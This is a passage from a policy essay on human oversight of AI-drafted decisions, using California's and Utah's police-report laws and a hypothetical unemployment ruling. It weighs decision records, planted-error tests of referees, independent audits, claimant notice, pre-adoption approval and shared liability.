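California's Senate Bill 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025, requires some of these records for police reports, where Axon's Draft One had drawn criticism for not keeping the model's text. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a report written with AI must name every program used, and the officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first draft, which the Legislature's papers define as the initial text "produced solely by AI". A California Senate press release says that departments must keep this draft for as long as the final report, and identify who created the report and which footage they relied on.

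The law also provides that the draft is not the officer's own statement, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. This should make it harder for a lawyer to treat a corrected error as a change in the officer's story. Without this provision, officers would have a reason to leave errors uncorrected.

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had been in effect for five months when Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* called California the first state to require officers to disclose the use of AI. Utah requires a disclaimer on any police report or other law enforcement record that AI wrote wholly or partly, and the author must certify that they read it and reviewed it for accuracy. The law does not require anyone to keep or disclose the draft, so a defence lawyer in Utah can learn that AI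 wrote some of a report but not which part. The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported California's law because judges, defence lawyers and auditors could compare the AI draft with the final report.

In the dismissed worker's case, the California rule would settle whether the model or the referee wrote "The claimant acknowledged the policy." If the sentence appeared in both the draft and the ruling, the model wrote it and the referee left it in. It would still be unclear whether the referee believed the sentence, missed it or never read it.

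The definition of a first draft also seems to leave a loophole. An officer who dislikes the first version could have the tool write a second and edit that one. If the department kept only the first, anyone comparing it with the report would credit the officer with words the software wrote in the second. Keeping every version would fix this, and text takes up very little storage. The larger burden is legal work, since lawyers will ask for the drafts and argue about each difference. Axon raised this objection when it defended discarding drafts.

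### A decision record for the dismissed worker

The table shows an invented record for the warehouse ruling. One column describes a referee who skimmed the draft, and another a referee who checked it.

| Field | Referee who skimmed | Referee who checked | How somebody could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence seen | Recording not opened | Recording played from minute 11 to minute 19; email exhibit opened | Let the recording play unheard |
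| Rule version | State misconduct rule in force on the date of dismissal | Same | Let the system fill it in for every case, unchecked |
| Model version and prompt | Model name and release date; full template, including the "acknowledgement" heading | Same | Name the product and omit the template |
| Draft | Full text as generated | Same, plus a second draft written after the correction | Generate several drafts and save one |
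| Edits | None | "The claimant acknowledged the policy" struck out | Change a few harmless words in every draft |
| Referee's own finding on each element | "Knew the rule: yes, as in draft" | "Knew the rule: manager says policy emailed; worker not asked" | Copy the draft in other words |
| Time spent, beside the time allowed | 2 minutes of 15 | 24 minutes of 15 | Leave the file open over lunch |
| Reviewer | None | A second referee, named, who replayed the same passage | Pick a colleague who always agrees |

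The referee's own finding on each element would best show whether the referee had simply approved the draft, provided that the referee had to write it before seeing the draft and the system recorded the time. It is the only field that requires the referee to add something about the case. A referee who had only skimmed the case would have to guess, writing something like "yes, she knew" without citing evidence.

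The other fields are harder to interpret. An unopened recording proves little about a referee who heard the testimony in person and took good notes. A ruling without edits could mean that the draft was right. The time spent is informative only in extreme cases, such as the 1.2-second average in the Cigna records. But the fields are harder to fake together than separately. For example, a referee who plays the recording without listening still has to write down something that the worker or the manager said.

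The prompt field covers the agency's role. A reviewer who saw the "acknowledgement" heading in 40 files with the same false finding would look for the person who wrote the template. The worker's file lacked this information, which was needed to divide responsibility by what each person did.

Writing four short findings might add five minutes to each case. Suppose the warehouse agency has ten referees who together issue 6,000 rulings a year. The added time would be 500 hours, about a third of one referee's working year. The agency could skip the findings for late appeals, where the dates decide the outcome.

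A more serious objection is that this record is also surveillance. It shows a manager when each referee opened a file, how long they took and what they got wrong. If the log shows that referees take nine minutes on average, the manager may cut the allowance to nine. Referees may also start wording their findings to protect themselves, and some may leave. Chaturvedi and colleagues count the conflict between traceability and privacy among the tensions that no existing framework resolves, since the record is itself sensitive data, and this one also contains a lot about the referees.

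The agency could limit this harm by restricting access to referees' logs. Managers, who set the monthly targets, would see totals for the office. Only the quality reviewer and the appeals board, who judge the rulings, could open an individual referee's log. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar split for AI companies, in which an outside supervisor reads the whole record and the public reads a summary. Referees would have to trust the agency to keep to these restrictions, and a union would reasonably want them in writing.

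### Sampling, planted errors and time to check

Records are useful only if somebody reads them, and nobody can read all 6,000. A random sample is a good way to find a pattern. If 5 per cent of the agency's rulings contained a false acknowledgement, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one. Checking the sample would take about 50 hours of listening to hearings, which an agency of this size can manage once a year. But the other 5,940 claimants would get no protection unless the agency acted on the pattern and searched for similar cases. The Home Office checked a smaller share of its asylum summaries, about 0.3 per cent on Open Rights Group's estimate.

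The people who run an office can undermine a sample by choosing easy cases or by changing what counts as an error after seeing the results. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect such measures to be gamed "from the day they matter". They would have an outsider keep the raw logs and timestamps, and publish any change to the counting rules.

A sample shows how often drafts are wrong, but not whether referees would have noticed. An agency could measure that by planting errors. Similarly, airport baggage scanners sometimes add the image of a weapon to a harmless bag, then tell the screener whether they spotted it. In the unemployment office, the software would insert a false finding into a small number of real drafts. When the referee signed, it would reveal the planted sentence, remove it and prompt the referee to review the ruling again. The system would have to block any ruling that still contained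 a planted error.

Suppose each of the ten referees gets 20 of these drafts a year, and the office catches 80 of the 200. Its true catch rate, *c* in the formula for signed errors, is then probably between about 33 and 47 per cent. An office can't estimate *c* from signed rulings alone, because nobody knows which errors the drafts contained. The estimate for one referee is much less certain. Eight catches out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 22 to 61 per cent, so a manager who ranked referees by score could easily be ranking them on chance differences.

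Planting errors in old cases would be safer, because those rulings have already gone out. But a referee who didn't attend the hearing can't check the draft against memory, so the exercise would test a different skill. Reviewing 200 extra drafts at fifteen minutes each would also take 50 hours.

Staff will dislike being tricked, so the agency should at least tell them that it plants errors. Knowing this may make them more alert, which would be a benefit but would also inflate the measured detection rate. Referees could learn to recognise the planted sentences and look only for those, so the agency should copy them from mistakes that appeals have exposed. A log showing that a referee missed 12 of 20 planted errors would give every claimant whose case that referee decided an argument for a new hearing. Few agencies will volunteer for that, so a legislature or an appeals board would probably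 have to require the test.

Planted errors also make edit rates easier to interpret. LAAF uses how often reviewers override the model and how long they take as indicators for its third layer. These numbers are ambiguous on their own, and Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had rarely measured override rates in working systems. Suppose two referees each change 3 per cent of their drafts. If one catches 16 of 20 planted errors and the other catches two, the first is probably checking good drafts and the second is probably not checking. If an agency set a minimum edit rate instead, referees would make needless edits, most of them harmless but a few of them spoiling sound rulings. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against scoring organisations on how often they stop something, and prefer to count the decisions that changed after somebody challenged them.

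None of this helps a referee who has no time to check. The public policy scholar Ben Green said that the people who oversee Gmail's spam filter "are on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Chaturvedi and colleagues want organisations to compare the expected number of reviews with the number their reviewers can handle. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing, for AI companies, how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes an independent team to check it. A drafting office could publish the number of drafts its tool produces each week beside the number its referees can properly check.

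In the warehouse office, raising the allowance from fifteen minutes to thirty would add 1,500 hours a year, or roughly one more referee. If the agency doesn't hire one, the queue grows, and some of the people in it can't pay their rent. A fixed minimum time for every ruling would waste hours on late appeals, and referees could satisfy it by leaving files open. Setting the allowance by type of case and testing it with planted errors makes more sense.

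### Who does the auditing

An office that audits itself can choose not to look for its own mistakes. Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow a test of independence from NASA, which has a separate team check software that astronauts' lives depend on. The team has its own managers and budget because technical independence alone is not enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues also cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where the regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft and two crashes killed 346 people. For the warehouse agency, this test would rule out an auditor paid by the drafting tool's vendor, and probably one whose contract the agency's director can end.

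An auditor also needs some power over the result. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish an evaluator, who can look and warn, from a supervisor, who can stop something. An appeals board that could suspend a single template would be a supervisor with modest power. But a supervisor may not use its power. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Switzerland's financial regulator expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

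Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both asylum tools, commission an independent audit of their accuracy in live use and publish the findings. It also wants the independent inspector to examine them. The group's own investigation shows how slow the alternative is. It took six months and drew on eleven parliamentary questions, two letters to a minister and six responses to freedom of information requests. An audit would take money and staff time, and could delay cases if experts had to leave casework to help. The cost is probably small compared with that of finding errors one appeal at a time, but nobody has published a figure for either.

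### Notice, correction and a fresh look

Audits protect claimants as a group, and a right to challenge also lets an individual claimant act. That right depends on notice, because a worker who doesn't know that a model drafted the ruling has no reason to ask for the draft. Asylum applicants in the UK still get no such notice. California's and Utah's police laws require it in the report itself, which takes little effort. But readers soon stop noticing a standard line on every document, and it doesn't show them which finding to doubt. A more useful notice would name the findings that the model drafted and offer a copy of the draft.

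Claimants could prevent more errors if they saw the summary before anyone relied on it. Suppose the agency in the warehouse case sent the worker and the employer the model's summary of the hearing and gave them seven days to correct it. The worker would very likely notice the sentence about acknowledging the policy. The referee would then have an objection to resolve before signing.

Letting both sides correct the summary would delay every case by at least a week, and some claimants would need translation or help reading it. Either side may try to add arguments that it forgot to make at the hearing, so the agency would have to limit corrections to what people said there. The agency might also treat silence as consent. If a worker missed the seven-day deadline, the board could hold the false sentence against them because they had the chance to correct it. The job of checking the model would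 then have passed from an overloaded referee to an unpaid claimant. The rule would need to provide that failing to correct a summary proves nothing.

An appeal is less independent than it seems, because the ruling the appeals board reads is the model's draft, signed by the referee. Like the referee, the board's members see the draft's version of the facts first. To form a view that the draft hasn't influenced, someone must look at the evidence before reading the ruling.

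Bao and colleagues used this order when they compared their system with three intensive care clinicians. Each clinician first predicted whether a patient would survive, then saw the system's prediction and reviewed it. Across 72 cases, the clinicians took a median of 3.4 minutes to make their own predictions and a median of 1.2 minutes to do the reviews. This order is practical, at least for a short question with a clear answer. An appeals board that had to listen to a 50-minute hearing and decide four elements afresh would need far longer.

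The board could reduce the work by narrowing the question. The worker would name the disputed finding, and a board member who had not seen the ruling would get the transcript and be asked only whether the worker acknowledged the policy. The member would answer in writing before opening the file. This catches false findings but misses omissions, because a claimant can't always tell what the ruling left out. It also protects only people who appeal. Cigna expected one patient in twenty to appeal, so an agency that relied on appeals alone would leave most errors in place. The agency could send a random sample of unappealed refusals through the same blind check.

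### Approval before adoption

All of these measures rest on the assumption that the agency should be using the tool. Green (2021) would first require the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to give empirical evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

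Under this rule, the warehouse agency would have had to show that referees with fifteen minutes and a monthly target catch false findings, not just state that "a referee reviews every draft". A pilot with planted errors could provide that evidence with a few hundred drafts. Comparing final decisions would take thousands, as the Home Office's pilot showed, because real errors are rare and reviewers disagree about them. If the pilot found that referees caught 40 per cent of the planted errors, the public could debate whether that was good enough or whether the tool should only summarise.

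Green's rule puts the burden of proof on the agency, which has the data, and requires the evidence before anyone loses a benefit. But a small agency may lack the staff to run a pilot, and approval could take a year while the queue grows. The rule also favours the old process, which needs no approval even though it has tired referees and unmeasured errors of its own. An agency could address this by planting errors in rulings that referees write from notes, or by auditing those rulings, and publishing the results for both processes.

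Approval also goes out of date. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers update models after release and organisations change their prompts, so the system that a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. Green's rule would need to require a new test whenever the model or template changes. The public may not look closely either. A hearing about an unemployment office's software may attract only the vendor, a union and two campaigners. Even so, the manager would have had to explain publicly why fifteen minutes was enough.

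### Sharing the cost of an error

When a checked, approved system still produces a wrong ruling, someone has to be held responsible. Bao and colleagues note that accountability depends on what each party can know and control. They report that in 2026 the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, proposed sharing responsibility for clinical AI among the developer, the hospital and the clinician.

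The AMA is an interested party. Its 2018 policy called only for exploring questions of liability. In its position on the federal government's 2025 AI plan, the AMA wanted liability to be "appropriately apportioned" and physicians' liability for AI errors to be limited. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports that in June the association called for physician oversight wherever AI affects care or coverage decisions. Doctors would keep authority over the result while paying less when it is wrong, which looks self-serving. But the two positions are compatible if physicians answer for their own review and not for defects they couldn't have found.

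The warehouse case shows how the cost might be divided. The vendor would owe a share if it had supplied the "acknowledgement" heading as a default, or had known that the model invented findings and not told its customers. The agency would owe most of the rest, since it set the allowance and the target. The referee would owe something only if they had the time and evidence to check the draft but signed without doing so. Each of these points depends on the decision record, so an agency that kept no draft or prompt would struggle to pass any of the cost to its vendor.

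Sharing liability has drawbacks. The agency, the vendor and the referee can blame each other for years while the worker waits. A party that pays a third of the cost of an error has less reason to prevent it than one that pays all of it. Vendors may raise prices or use their contracts to shift liability back to the agency, and a small agency has little bargaining power against a large AI company. Referees might demand insurance or refuse to sign drafts.

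The agency could spare the worker most of this by paying the full benefit, and any further compensation the law allows, as soon as the appeal succeeds. It would then recover the vendor's share under their contract. The organisations that chose the arrangement would bear the delay and the legal costs, and a vendor facing such claims would have a reason to check how often its tool invents an acknowledgement.
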